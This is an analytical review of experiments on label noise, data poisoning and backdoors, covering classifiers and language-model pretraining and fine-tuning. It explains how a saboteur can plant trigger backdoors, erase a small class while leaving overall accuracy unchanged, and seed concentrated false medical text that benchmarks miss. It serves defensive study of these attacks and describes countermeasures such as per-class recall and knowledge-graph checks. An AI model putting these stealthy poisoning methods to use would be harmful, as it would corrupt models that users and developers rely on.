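Polluted test data can also hide damage. When Mohammed and colleagues flipped labels in both the training and test parts of a two-class table, scores began to rise again once more than half the labels were flipped. In an extreme case, with 90% flipped in both parts, a model that has learned the flipped labels might be right on only 10% of real cases but would score 82% on the corrupted test. The same thing happens on a smaller scale whenever both parts contain the same consistent mistake, as with the supplier who labels every husky a wolf.

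For regression, random noise in the test answers can make a model look better or worse, depending on how good it is. Let $E$ be the model's average squared error on clean answers and $V$ the variance of those answers, so that $R^2 = 1 - E/V$. The noise adds the same amount $s$ to both $E$ and $V$, so the score becomes $1 - (E+s)/(V+s)$, which is closer to zero. A noisy test set therefore exaggerates the damage to a model whose $R^2$ is positive and understates the damage to one whose $R^2$ is negative. Mohammed and colleagues describe this pattern, though in one sentence they seem to have swapped the perceived and actual scores.

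A regression line flattened by noise in the features is wrong for clean inputs, but it is the best line for inputs with the same noise. In the regression experiments, feature errors did the most harm when the training data was clean and the test data was noisy, and several algorithms performed well when both were noisy. A noisy test set is appropriate if the errors come from a bad sensor that will also be used in practice, but not if a saboteur added them to the training data. Differences in cleaning can also distort a comparison. Nevin (2025), in *The effects of mismatched train and test data cleaning pipelines*, found that cleaning the training and test sets in different ways sometimes improved a regression model's test score.

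### Errors that someone chose

Researchers have known since at least 2012 that a few well-chosen records can do far more damage than random errors. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) added records optimised to increase a classifier's errors. With about 100 handwritten digits as training data, one added record raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Under the limits from the previous section, an adversary with 1% of the records can cause only about 1% error in an ideal learner. The support vector machine did far worse because it minimises a penalty that grows with a record's distance from the boundary, so a single record in the wrong place can move the boundary a long way.

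Linear regression has the same weakness, but worse, because it squares each error, so a record ten times as far from the line as another counts a hundred times as much. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) showed in *Manipulating Machine Learning* that optimised records raised the error of linear models on house prices, loans and doses of the blood thinner warfarin.

Newer attacks can also leave every label correct. The survey by Zhao and colleagues describes methods that reduce the performance of deep networks by changing only the input values, and only slightly. A person checking the labels would find no errors, because each label would still fit its record. The survey also describes attacks on a subpopulation, which ruin the model's accuracy on one group of inputs and preserve it on the rest.

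Khan and Abusaqer tested two ways of adding about the same number of false labels to a set of digit images. In one run, they randomly flipped 5% of the labels, about 400 images, which spread the errors over all the classes and lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 2.4 points. In a separate run, they put a small white square on 5% of the images and gave all of them the label of one class. Accuracy on clean images didn't fall, but 98.6% of test images from the other classes were assigned to that class once they had the square. Because the false labels were tied to one feature, an attacker could add it to an image and almost always get the chosen class.

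This second run creates a backdoor, so it wouldn't help someone who wants a generally bad model. But it shows why the gradual curves for random errors, with their tolerance of 20%, can't be used to set a safe limit for errors in general.

### A small class can vanish from the average

A saboteur can ruin a model for one class and leave its overall accuracy almost unchanged, if the class is small enough. Let β be the class's share of the test data, $a$ the share of that class the model gets right, and $b$ the share of everything else it gets right. Overall accuracy is then

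$$\text{accuracy} = \beta a + (1-\beta) b$$

If an attack lowers $a$ to $a'$ and doesn't affect $b$, overall accuracy falls by β($a$ − $a'$). This loss can't exceed β, because $a$ and $a'$ are both between 0 and 1. In a test with 1,000 equally common classes, an attack can make the model get every example of one class wrong while lowering overall accuracy by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

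Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, trained a small neural network to tell six kinds of vehicle apart by sound. The data consisted of about 9,600 recordings of single vehicles at intersections in Melbourne, 84.4% of them cars and 2.7% trucks. The network reached an accuracy of 87.6%. Dahme then changed the label of 48 truck recordings, 0.5% of the data, to "car". The retrained network mistook 95.7% of the trucks in the test set for cars, but its overall accuracy was still 87.6%.

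If the same 48 errors had occurred in randomly chosen recordings, about 40 would have affected cars and only one or two would have affected trucks. The corruption rate would have been the same, but nearly all of the 180 or so trucks in the training set would have kept their labels.

The bound is valid, but the experiment is weaker evidence than its headline suggests. If the original network had recognised nearly all the trucks, misclassifying 95.7% of them would have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points, to 85.0%. Dahme reports no fall, so either accuracy on other vehicles rose by almost exactly enough to offset the loss, or the original network was already getting most trucks wrong. By his figures, the original network mistook almost no trucks for cars, but it could have mistaken them for buses. A program that always answers "car" would score 84.4% on this data, so the original network had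 only about a three-point advantage to lose.

There are other reasons for caution. The 48 changed labels covered only about 26% of the trucks in the training set, so if trucks were easy to tell from cars by sound, a good learner should still have recognized them. Changing 96 or 192 labels had practically the same effect as changing 48, which is odd if the labels were the cause. The training set also had only about 182 trucks, fewer than the 192 labels reported as changed. The reported percentages fit a test set of 39 trucks. Someone should repeat the experiment on a larger class, and publish how many trucks the clean model gets right, before anyone cites 48 labels as enough to stop a classifier from recognizing trucks.

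The bound holds only if $b$ doesn't fall, though Dahme also claims that it holds for any method of attack. An attack that also makes the network classify cars as trucks would lower overall accuracy by much more than 2.7 points, because cars are so common. To stay hidden, a saboteur has to make the network mistake the small class for the big one, as Dahme did.

A team can easily fix this by measuring recall for each class and taking a plain average over the six. That average would drop by up to nearly 17 percentage points if the model stopped recognizing trucks. The averaged F1 in Mohammed and colleagues' study would also reveal such a loss. This works only for groups that are recorded in the data. If the saboteur relabels only the diesel trucks, and no one has recorded which trucks are diesel, the average over all trucks hides the drop.

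### Deep networks and massive noise

In *Deep Learning Is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled examples to a set of handwritten digits for each correctly labelled one. A deep neural network trained on the mixture still recognised more than 90% of clean test digits. The researchers also obtained good results with photographs, using fewer randomly labelled examples for each correct one.

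Among 100 labels drawn at random from ten digits, about ten will be right by chance. Adding the one correct example makes about 11 right labels out of 101, against about ten for each of the nine wrong digits. About 89% of the labels are false, but the right one is still the most common, and the network can detect this very small lead if there is enough data.

Rolnick and colleagues found that training requires more clean data as the ratio of bad labels to good ones rises. They added bad labels without removing good ones, so their results apply to blending datasets but not to editing records, which reduces the number of correct records. A company with 800 loans can't count on the same tolerance for bad labels. In tests by Mohammed and colleagues on small tables, neural networks were among the algorithms most sensitive to wrong labels, even though some had ten hidden layers.

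The training procedure also matters, since a large network can memorise false labels. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained standard image networks on completely random labels, and the networks fitted them almost perfectly. When only some labels are wrong, and the errors are random, a network usually learns the common pattern before it memorises the exceptions. A team can therefore limit the damage by stopping training early, but it needs clean test data to know when to stop. Zhao and colleagues warn that a network can also memorise poisoned samples while performing almost normally on everything else, so the poison affects only the inputs it was made for.

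Later experiments replaced artificial flips with more natural mistakes. In *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2020) mixed wrongly labelled images from web searches into the training data at controlled rates. These errors harmed the networks much less than random flips at the same rate. Many of the web images showed something outside the task, which makes them closer to irrelevant than to contradictory data. But Jiang and colleagues also found that networks trained on such images may not learn the common pattern first, which makes early stopping a less dependable safeguard.

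None of these experiments used errors that favoured a wrong label enough to make it more common than the right one. Rolnick and colleagues tested errors that favoured easily confused classes, and the networks tolerated them as long as the right label remained the most common. With 100 random labels added for each correct one, the right label leads by only one label in 101. If 12 of every 100 labels added to images of a seven were "one", instead of the ten expected by chance, "one" would become the most common label for a seven, and a larger dataset would reinforce the error.

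## Experiments that mix poor text into language-model pretraining

Pretraining, a language model's first training on a large body of text, does not require assigned labels like those in the previous section's experiments. The model receives the beginning of a passage and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the correct answer is the token that follows in the text. Researchers measure the result by the loss on clean test text. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 3.4 corresponds to a typical probability of about one in 30, and guessing uniformly at random among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 10.8.

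How much harm poor text does depends on whether it is added to good text or replaces it. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, define a mixture as a set of weights that sum to one, where each weight is the probability of drawing training text from a particular source. If the number of training tokens is fixed, a larger weight for a poor source means fewer tokens from the others.

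Suppose a team has 100 billion good tokens and enough computing power to train on 100 billion tokens. If it adds 100 billion poor tokens and samples at random from the combined collection, the model will see only half of the good text, even though none was deleted. To add the poor text without reducing the amount of good text the model sees, the team would also have to double its training.

### Replacing clean samples with scrambled ones

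Subramanyam and colleagues replaced good text. They trained a small eight-layer model on 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens from C4, a cleaned collection of English web pages, with a single pass over each dataset. In up to half of the samples, they swapped 50% of the tokens for random ones. The dataset stayed the same size, so every scrambled sample took the place of a clean one. These are the test losses, averaged over three runs:

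| Samples scrambled | 100 million tokens | 1 billion tokens | 10 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.40 | 3.82 | 3.58 |
| 10% | 4.46 | 3.84 | 3.59 |
| 25% | 4.54 | 3.88 | 3.62 |
| 50% | 4.70 | 3.95 | 3.67 |

To describe such results, they added a quality term to the Chinchilla law, a widely used formula that predicts a language model's loss from its size and the amount of training text:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}Q^{\gamma}} + E$$

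Here $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $Q$ is the share of samples left clean. $E$ is the loss that remains however large the model and dataset are, and the other letters are constants. All the models for a given task were the same size, so the experiments fitted only the data part of the law.

The effective sample size follows from the middle term. Because $D^{\beta}Q^{\gamma}$ equals $(D \cdot Q^{\gamma/\beta})^{\beta}$, the law gives a corrupted dataset the same loss as a clean one of size

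$$D_{\text{eff}} = D \cdot Q^{\gamma/\beta}$$

For next-token prediction, γ and β were both about 0.40, so the exponent is about 1.0. With 30% of the samples scrambled, training on 10,000 samples gives about the same loss as training on the 7,000 clean ones alone. By this fit, scrambled samples have almost no effect on the loss, so deleting them would give about the same result with less computing.

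The exponent γ describes how the loss responds to data quality, not how the effective amount of data does. In their appendix, Subramanyam and colleagues define γ as β times a separate exponent for usable information, and that separate exponent is the one to compare with theory. For next-token prediction it is 1.0, the same value as in their lemma for random noise added to numerical data. However, they conclude from γ being well below 1 that effective data shrinks more slowly than quality, which they call sublinear decay, and they take this as a sign that language models are more robust than theory suggests. Halving $Q$ raises the data term by only 32%, but halving the amount of clean text raises it by the same percentage.

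The raw losses suggest that scrambled text did some harm in the largest dataset. With half its samples scrambled, this 10-billion-token dataset gave a loss of 3.67. A straight line between the clean results for 1 billion and 10 billion tokens, drawn on a logarithmic scale, reaches that loss at 4.4 billion tokens. The real curve bends below this line, so clean data would reach the same loss with fewer tokens, perhaps 3.4 billion. The half-scrambled dataset had 5 billion tokens in clean samples, so the model probably did worse than it would have on those samples alone. The fitted law misses this harm, since it predicts a rise in loss of 0.05 where the experiment found 0.09. One possible reason is that such a small model had little capacity left, but the experiment didn't vary the model's size.

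In a second experiment, on English-to-German translation, γ was about 0.17 and β about 0.25, which gives an exponent of 0.7. A dataset with half of its sentence pairs corrupted is then worth about 62% of a clean one, so each corrupted pair has about a quarter of a clean pair's value. But the corruption was milder, because Subramanyam and colleagues replaced half of the tokens in a corrupted pair with padding, a blank filler, which removes words without adding wrong ones. The lower exponent is therefore weak evidence about inaccurate translations.

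A low γ can also be a sign of bad training. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Cutting it to a hundredth of its normal value reduced γ to 0.04, because the model was learning so little that the quality of its training text hardly mattered.

### Adding junk and training for longer

In the experiments of Mohri and colleagues, the original text stayed in the collection and the amount of training could grow. They looked for the lowest loss that a dataset can give if computing costs nothing:

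$$\mathcal{L}^{\star}(D) = \min_{M,\,N}\ \text{loss of a model with } M \text{ parameters after } N \text{ training steps on } D$$

The researchers drew about 670 million tokens at random from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and trained models of several sizes on them. They varied the number of training steps widely, so the longest runs passed over the text many times. For each model, they tuned the weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small and makes memorising harder. They averaged the test loss over C4 and two collections of educational text.

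They then added two kinds of junk to the pool. One was the random letter strings described earlier, built from a vocabulary of 10,000 invented words. The other was real web documents from outside the pool, with the words of each document shuffled. The largest addition was eight times the size of the pool, which left about a tenth of the combined text intact.

The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did worse with every amount of junk, however long it trained. After about 11 billion training tokens, a model with 330 million parameters had a lower loss with most of the shuffled mixes than with the original pool alone. With eight parts of shuffled text to one of original, its loss was still above the pool's after 100 billion tokens, but it was falling, and Mohri and colleagues expect it to drop below the pool's too. With random strings, the larger models came close to matching their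 results on the pool alone, and the gaps were still shrinking as model size grew. Adding 20% random strings helped slightly. Mohri and colleagues suggest that this discouraged overfitting, or that the strings, with their short words and spaces, happened to resemble natural text.

Shuffled documents are more useful as training data than they look, because they came from pages that weren't in the pool. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still has "France" and "Paris" in the same document, so a model can learn that the words are related. A saboteur who shuffled the pool's own documents would destroy their word order without adding new documents. The experiment didn't test this kind of direct modification.

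Shuffled text also did some damage that didn't show in the average loss. At the start of a document, nothing indicates whether ordinary or shuffled text will follow. When Mohri and colleagues measured the loss on the first token alone, the mix with twice as much shuffled text as original lost its advantage over the pool. They don't expect larger models to fix this, but they consider it minor because most uses involve more than a few tokens.

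The greater harm is the extra computing. With eight parts of junk to one of original text, one pass over the original text takes nine times as many training tokens. If the team's budget is fixed and good text is plentiful, the junk displaces most of the good text, and the results for replacing good text with junk apply. The pools with injected junk performed worse at low budgets. So a saboteur who adds junk may waste a company's money even if a big enough budget would make up for the damage.

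### Why a larger model copes better

Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model can process poor text in components that don't interfere with those for good text, while a small model has to use the same components for both. They prove this for a much simpler model that predicts a list of numbers $y$ from another list $x$ by multiplying $x$ by a matrix. The matrix's rank $r$, roughly the number of independent patterns it can hold, represents model size.

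The data comes from several tasks, each with one pattern to learn, and the inputs of different tasks have nothing in common. Each independent pattern in the combined data has a strength $\sigma_j$. If the patterns are sorted from strongest to weakest, the lowest possible average squared error is

$$\sum_{j>r}\sigma_j^2 + \text{noise}$$

The learner keeps only the $r$ strongest patterns. For example, a dataset might have eight junk records for every useful one, where the junk and useful tasks are equally hard and have unrelated outputs. A pattern's $\sigma^2$ grows in proportion to its share of the data, so the junk pattern's is eight times the useful one's. A learner of rank 1 then minimises its average error by learning the junk task and ignoring the useful one, while a learner of rank 2 learns both fully.

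The proof requires the inputs to be separated, so that the learner can tell exactly which task each record belongs to. Random letter strings nearly meet this condition, because a few invented words are enough to identify them. Shuffled text is harder to recognise from its first words, and Mohri and colleagues think this is why it confuses small models more. A false statement worded like a true one violates the condition, and in this theoretical model, giving the learner more capacity does not solve the problem.

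The proof also doesn't account for the amount of data or the length of training, both of which mattered in an earlier experiment on how much knowledge models store. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on biographies of invented people, which gave each person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. Because the facts were random, Allen-Zhu and Li could calculate how many bits each model had stored. Without junk data, a model stored about two bits per parameter if each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, and about one bit if it appeared 100 times.

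Allen-Zhu and Li then made seven eighths of the training tokens junk, using biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million other invented people. The typical junk person appeared less than once in the whole training run, so the model had almost no chance to learn those facts. The junk was added to the useful data without displacing any of it, because training ran eight times as long and each useful fact still appeared 100 times. Even so, the amount of useful knowledge the model stored fell by a factor of up to 20.

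| Times the model met each useful fact, with 7/8 junk | Useful knowledge stored, compared with 100 meetings and no junk |
|---|---|
| 100 | up to 20 times less |
| 300 | 3 times less |
| 600 | 1.5 times less |
| 1,000 | 1.3 times less |

The model in the last row needed 80 times as much training as the clean comparison and still performed worse. As in the experiments with shuffled text, longer training recovers most of the lost performance, but few teams would train for that much longer.

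None of this junk was inaccurate, since each junk biography correctly described an invented person and contradicted nothing in the useful biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li compare such text to web pages that list the serial numbers of random products. The damage depended on how varied the junk was. When the junk biographies covered only 1,000 people, and so repeated the same facts, the model stored as much useful knowledge as it did without junk.

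Random strings did little harm to large models in the tests by Mohri and colleagues, but random biographies did a great deal of harm in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment. One difference is that the junk biographies had exactly the same form as the useful ones, so nothing in the wording showed which names were worth remembering. When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token in front of every useful biography, the loss fell from a factor of 20 to a factor of two after 100 exposures, and disappeared after 300. They liken this token to a web address such as wikipedia.org at the start of each paragraph. The model learned from the text alone that the token marked good data.

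The two studies also measured different things. Rare facts account for few of the tokens in ordinary web text, so a model could forget most of them while its average loss barely changed. Someone who wants a model to be ignorant of obscure subjects might therefore succeed with junk text that barely raises the model's average loss.

### When it pays to filter

Developers usually filter poor text out of web data before pretraining, which is the reverse of mixing it in. Besides adding junk text, Mohri and colleagues applied five standard filters to the same pool of 670 million tokens and compared the results with those from the unfiltered pool.

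| Filter | What it removes | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Documents with fewer than two common English words such as "the" or "of" | 50.4% |
| Repetition | Documents that repeat too many lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
| English | Documents that a classifier rates as unlikely to be English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | Everything above, plus what similar rules reject | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | Also duplicates and documents that a quality classifier scores low | 2.1% |

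The unfiltered pool was the worst of the six datasets when models trained with little compute and the best when they trained with a lot. Every model with at least 330 million parameters reached a lower loss on the unfiltered pool than on any filtered version, if it trained long enough. The 15-million-parameter model would probably never have reached as low a loss on the unfiltered pool as on the data from the first four filters.

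The strictest filter was at a disadvantage in this test because it left only about 14 million tokens. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline text, and large models still did better when trained on the full pool. However, the result is only weak evidence about the effect of inaccurate text. Much of what the filters removed was text in other languages, which may have been entirely correct, and a brief check of Common Crawl found few pages that contradict the answers to exam questions.

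A second theoretical model in their paper covers wrong answers. It treats a trained model's prediction as a vote among similar training records, so a filter improves the prediction only if it keeps a smaller share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. If 90% of the similar records are right, a filter that keeps half of the right ones and a quarter of the wrong ones raises the share of right answers to about 95%. A filter that keeps 1% of the right ones and 2% of the wrong ones lowers that share to about 82%, even if the rest of the collection looks clean.

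To find out how much computing a larger pool would need, Mohri and colleagues increased the pool to 10 billion tokens and compared it only with its RefinedWeb-filtered version. For a model with 1 billion parameters, unfiltered text overtook filtered text after about one pass over the smallest pool, three passes over a pool of 2 billion tokens, and ten over the largest. For a model with 80 million parameters, unfiltered text overtook filtered text on the smallest pool but not on the largest.

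They extended this trend to a collection of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and arrived at about 10³⁰ FLOP (basic arithmetic operations). They got similar answers whether they assumed 600 training tokens per parameter or four passes over the data. Their formula counts six operations per parameter per token, so the first assumption implies a model of about 17 trillion parameters that passes over the whole collection some 40 times. The second implies about 170 trillion parameters. They put the largest recent pretraining runs near 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 1/2,000 of their estimate, and cite a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030. The straight lines fit the data very closely, but the estimate extends them from 10 billion tokens to a collection 24,000 times as large.

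Mohri and colleagues state several other limits. They tested only dense models, in which every parameter is used for every prediction, and they didn't weight the data or train the models further after pretraining. Larger collections contain more duplicates than their small samples. Their web pages date from before 2023, so they include little machine-written text. On the smaller pools, loss sometimes rose again after 100 or more passes, so it isn't safe to assume that training can continue indefinitely. They expect filtering to remain important when computing power is the main constraint.

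*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) studied training limited by computing power. With the total number of training tokens fixed, it compared one pass over RefinedWeb text with ten passes over the best tenth of it, as ranked by a quality classifier. The single pass therefore used new but poorer documents in place of repeats of good ones. The repeated good text produced the better model at every budget tested, provided the weight decay was adjusted.

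Repetition still lowered scores. A model with 12.6 billion parameters averaged 0.489 on 22 tasks after ten passes over a small set, compared with 0.550 after one pass over a set ten times as large from the same strictly filtered source. With twice the weight decay, the ten-pass score was 0.523. Fang and colleagues expect that when text is much scarcer than computing power, a few passes over the looser set would instead beat many passes over the strict one.

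The two studies are compatible, because Fang and colleagues made only one pass over the looser text. Their 12.6-billion-parameter runs used about 2 × 10²² FLOP, far more than the roughly 6 × 10²⁰ at which unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb in the 10-billion-token pool. Which text works better therefore seems to depend on compute relative to the amount of text available, rather than on compute alone.

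More recent work fits this pattern. In *TBDFiltering* (2026), models trained on 172 billion tokens of filtered web text did better on eight common tasks than models trained on a random sample of the same size. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports that training for several passes over small, high-quality sets of German text consistently worked better than one pass over larger, less filtered sets. But a filter can be too strict. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), training on a selection of top-quality text so narrow that it had to be repeated led to a loss of 2.80 after 30 billion tokens, compared with 2.33 for a broader selection.

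Repetition is also a reason not to apply the formula $D \cdot Q^{\gamma/\beta}$ too widely. Subramanyam and colleagues fitted it to single passes, and *InfoLaw* (2026) reports that conventional scaling laws work well on text without repeats but have a critical limitation when data is repeated and selected for quality. A tenth pass over a good document helps less than the first, so a poor document does less damage when it replaces that tenth pass than when it replaces a fresh document. Mixing in poor text should therefore hurt most when a team has more good text than it can train on, and least when it would otherwise repeat the same text dozens of times.

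### Blends with machine-written text

Text from other language models is now common in pretraining data, and some theorists have argued that even a little of it is dangerous. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) studied regression on a mix of true answers and answers generated by another model. They found that when as little as 1% of the data is generated, adding more data may not improve the result.

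More records don't cancel a consistent error, as with the dealer whose car prices were all 5% too high. But "collapse" here means only that the error stops falling, possibly at a very low level. If 1% of the answers are 10 units too high, the average answer is just 0.1 units too high.

Some of the dispute is over whether model output replaces the original data or is added to it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) had already examined models trained over many generations on the output of earlier models. When each generation's output replaced the previous data, performance got steadily worse. When the output accumulated beside the original human data, the decline stopped. This doesn't refute *Strong Model Collapse*, because an error can stay bounded even if more data won't remove it. In a later position paper, *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You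 Think* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues object that researchers use "model collapse" in several conflicting senses, and that some of the predicted disasters depend on unrealistic conditions.

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, tested replacement on real language models. They sorted web documents by educational quality and had a small language model rewrite some of them, for instance as tutorials. They then trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on about 21 billion tokens each. Every model had the same token budget, so rewritten text always replaced original text. The scores below are averages over 12 benchmarks, multiplied by 100.

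| Training text | Score |
|---|---|
| Low-quality web text only | 8.83 |
| Half low-quality web text, half rewritten low-quality text | 9.63 |
| High-quality web text only | 11.82 |
| Half high-quality web text, half rewritten low-quality text | 12.99 |
| Half high-quality web text, half rewritten high-quality text | 14.30 |

Replacing half of the good text with rewritten poor text raised the score by 1.17 points. In a separate check, random differences between runs were at most about half a point, so the gain is probably real. Every machine-written share tested, from 10% to 90%, gave better scores than a strong collection of ordinary web text, and shares between 60% and 80% gave the best. Training on rewritten text alone gave worse scores than mixing. For tutorials, the score fell from 14.30 to 12.32.

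These results are strong evidence against the claim that any machine-written text ruins a language model at ordinary scale. They don't settle the theoretical claim, which is about what happens as the dataset keeps growing, because every run stopped at 21 billion tokens. The machine-written text also consisted of rewritten human documents, not pages the generator wrote from scratch.

The scores may also overstate the quality of rewritten text. Niklaus and colleagues warn that question-and-answer formats resemble the benchmarks. Text rewritten as tables raised the score on one reading test by almost 19 points but lowered it on a test of everyday reasoning, where a model trained on ordinary web text did better.

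Niklaus and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems written by either Qwen 3 or SmolLM2, and those trained on SmolLM2's text scored higher, even though it was less tidy. In a sample of 1,000 problems from each, every Qwen 3 text had a separate problem and solution, while only 68% of SmolLM2's had a complete solution. The researchers attribute the result to the greater variety of SmolLM2's text, since its most common opening occurred three times, while 115 of the Qwen 3 texts opened with identical words. However, missing solutions differ from wrong ones, and the researchers didn't train models on deliberately false solutions.

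## Experiments that teach language models wrong answers

Mohri and colleagues expect a large language model to cope with irrelevant text but to learn the wrong answers in contradictory text. Their experiments with junk text support the first prediction. They didn't train a model on false statements, so their support for the second prediction is theoretical and comes from a model that treats an answer as a vote among similar training records.

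Let $p$ be the right answer's share of the vote. If a filter keeps a fraction $k_w$ of the wrong votes and a fraction $k_r$ of the right ones, it lowers the loss on the question by

$$-\ln\left(p+(1-p)\,\frac{k_w}{k_r}\right)$$

Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for pages that share keywords with exam questions, to see how often web text contradicts the truth. The language model GPT-5 mini judged whether each page supported or refuted the right answer. Most pages did neither. For medical genetics, the average was 2.80 supporting pages and 0.23 refuting ones, which makes $p$ about 92% if every page counts equally. A perfect filter would lower the loss by only 0.08. If a saboteur added enough false pages to bring $p$ down to 50%, the same filter would lower the loss by 0.69. So the case against filtering ordinary web text doesn't apply to deliberately falsified text.

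The formula doesn't include the size of the collection. Only pages relevant to the question count, so a few false pages could change the answer to a question that few other pages address.

### False facts in pretraining

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2025) tested the effect of putting medical misinformation into 0.001% of the training tokens, or one in 100,000. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful completions in response to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same.

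The increase is modest, and because adversarial prompts are meant to draw out harmful text, it doesn't show how often an ordinary patient would get a dangerous answer. Still, it is surprising that such a small share had any effect. It probably did because the false text was concentrated on a few subjects. NYU Langone, the New York health system where the research took place, describes the attacks as selective and aimed at medical topics. In a collection of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is a million tokens. If the collection has only 10 million accurate tokens on one vaccine, a million false ones make up 9% of the text about it.

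Benchmarks can miss such harm if few of their questions concern the poisoned subjects, just as overall accuracy can miss the loss of a small class. They can miss damage from fine-tuning in the same way. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about the same on three sets of medical questions before and after fine-tuning on poisoned answers.

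Alber and colleagues did better by checking the models' output against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relations between things such as drugs and diseases. This check caught 91.9% of the harmful passages, and about four in five of the passages it flagged were harmful. The check needs a trusted source of facts, which is easier to find in medicine than in most fields.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, used mathematics problems to test how large a majority correct answers need in the training data for a model to favor them. He trained small models from scratch on 5,000 problems, each appearing once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. He compared the probability the model gave to the correct solution with the total probability it gave to all the wrong solutions his error generator could have written.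 A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training data would give the correct solution a probability of 50%.

When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59.0% of the time. When all problems of a type used the same false rule, it gave the correct solution 48.8% of the time, or 49.3% among solutions of equal length. The model therefore slightly favoured correct solutions only when the errors followed no pattern.

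Krestnikov also added more random errors for each correct solution:

| Wrong solutions per correct one | Correct share if the model copies frequencies | Correct share measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% |

When the training data has four wrong solutions for every correct one, the model still gives the correct solution 36% of the probability. If the four wrong solutions divide the rest about equally, each gets 16%, so the model's most likely answer is still right. Wrong solutions that all follow one false rule don't split the probability this way. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons, and when 80% did, it preferred the false solution in 90%.

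The same thing happened with ordinary prose. Krestnikov changed names in half of a set of Wikipedia paragraphs, replacing every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo". The models preferred the true version of a new paragraph in 46% to 49% of comparisons, which is no better than chance.

A saboteur can also use different false rules for different problems. In a further test, the last digit of one number in the problem determined which of about ten wrong answers appeared. Models with 418 million to 3 billion parameters could learn this pattern, and the correct solution's share fell to between 43% and 45%, compared with 54% to 57% for random errors. The correct solution was still more likely than the specific wrong one that matched the pattern.

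These results need some caution. One false rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem, left the correct solution with 55.6%, and Krestnikov can't explain why. He also withdrew several claims from an earlier version after finding that his original measure exaggerated the preference for truth. It compared the correct solution with only one wrong one, so the model scored higher when it spread its probability over many errors. The study has a single author and covers formal mathematics much more thoroughly than factual text. Its main finding still matches the vote model's prediction and the theory for ordinary labels, where scattered errors lose to a smaller number of right answers.

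A model might also learn that some documents are unreliable. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) reports that false event mentions cluster in news articles, and that two mentions from the same article are both false about twice as often as expected by chance. A model could therefore treat one false statement in a document as a sign that others are likely. The evidence is indirect, because the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an article full of denials would count as full of falsehoods. If models do use such clues, adding a separate dataset of false text should do less harm than scattering the same false statements through reliable documents.

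### Wrong answers in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning sets are much smaller than pretraining sets, so one careless supplier or disloyal employee can corrupt a large share of the examples. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples about coding, finance, health or law, with 10% to 90% of the answers wrong. A language model then graded the results on 100 new questions in each field. The table shows how many answers it rated poor or dangerous when the errors in the training data were obvious.

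| Wrong answers in the training set | Coding | Finance | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 75% | 29 | 57 | 55 | 41 |
| 90% | 49 | 84 | 75 | 90 |

Accuracy starts to fall when somewhere between 25% and 50% of the training answers are wrong, and collapses between 50% and 75%. These figures contradict the statement in the paper's abstract that 10% to 25% incorrect data "dramatically" degrades performance.

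Only the number of top grades fell sharply at 10%. The grader rated 89 of the original model's finance answers excellent, but only 16 after fine-tuning with 10% wrong answers. The number stayed about the same with 25% wrong (14) and 50% wrong (17), so the wrong answers probably weren't the main cause of the drop. Fine-tuning itself may have made the answers shorter or plainer. Fine-tuning with only correct answers would have settled this, but Ouyang and colleagues used the original model, without fine-tuning, as their 100% correct case.

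Training on subtly wrong answers did less measurable damage. When 75% of the finance answers in the training data were subtly wrong, the automatic grader rated 3 of the model's 50 answers as dangerous, compared with 51 of about 100 when the errors were obvious. This could mean that subtle errors are less harmful, or that the grader failed to detect them in the model's answers.

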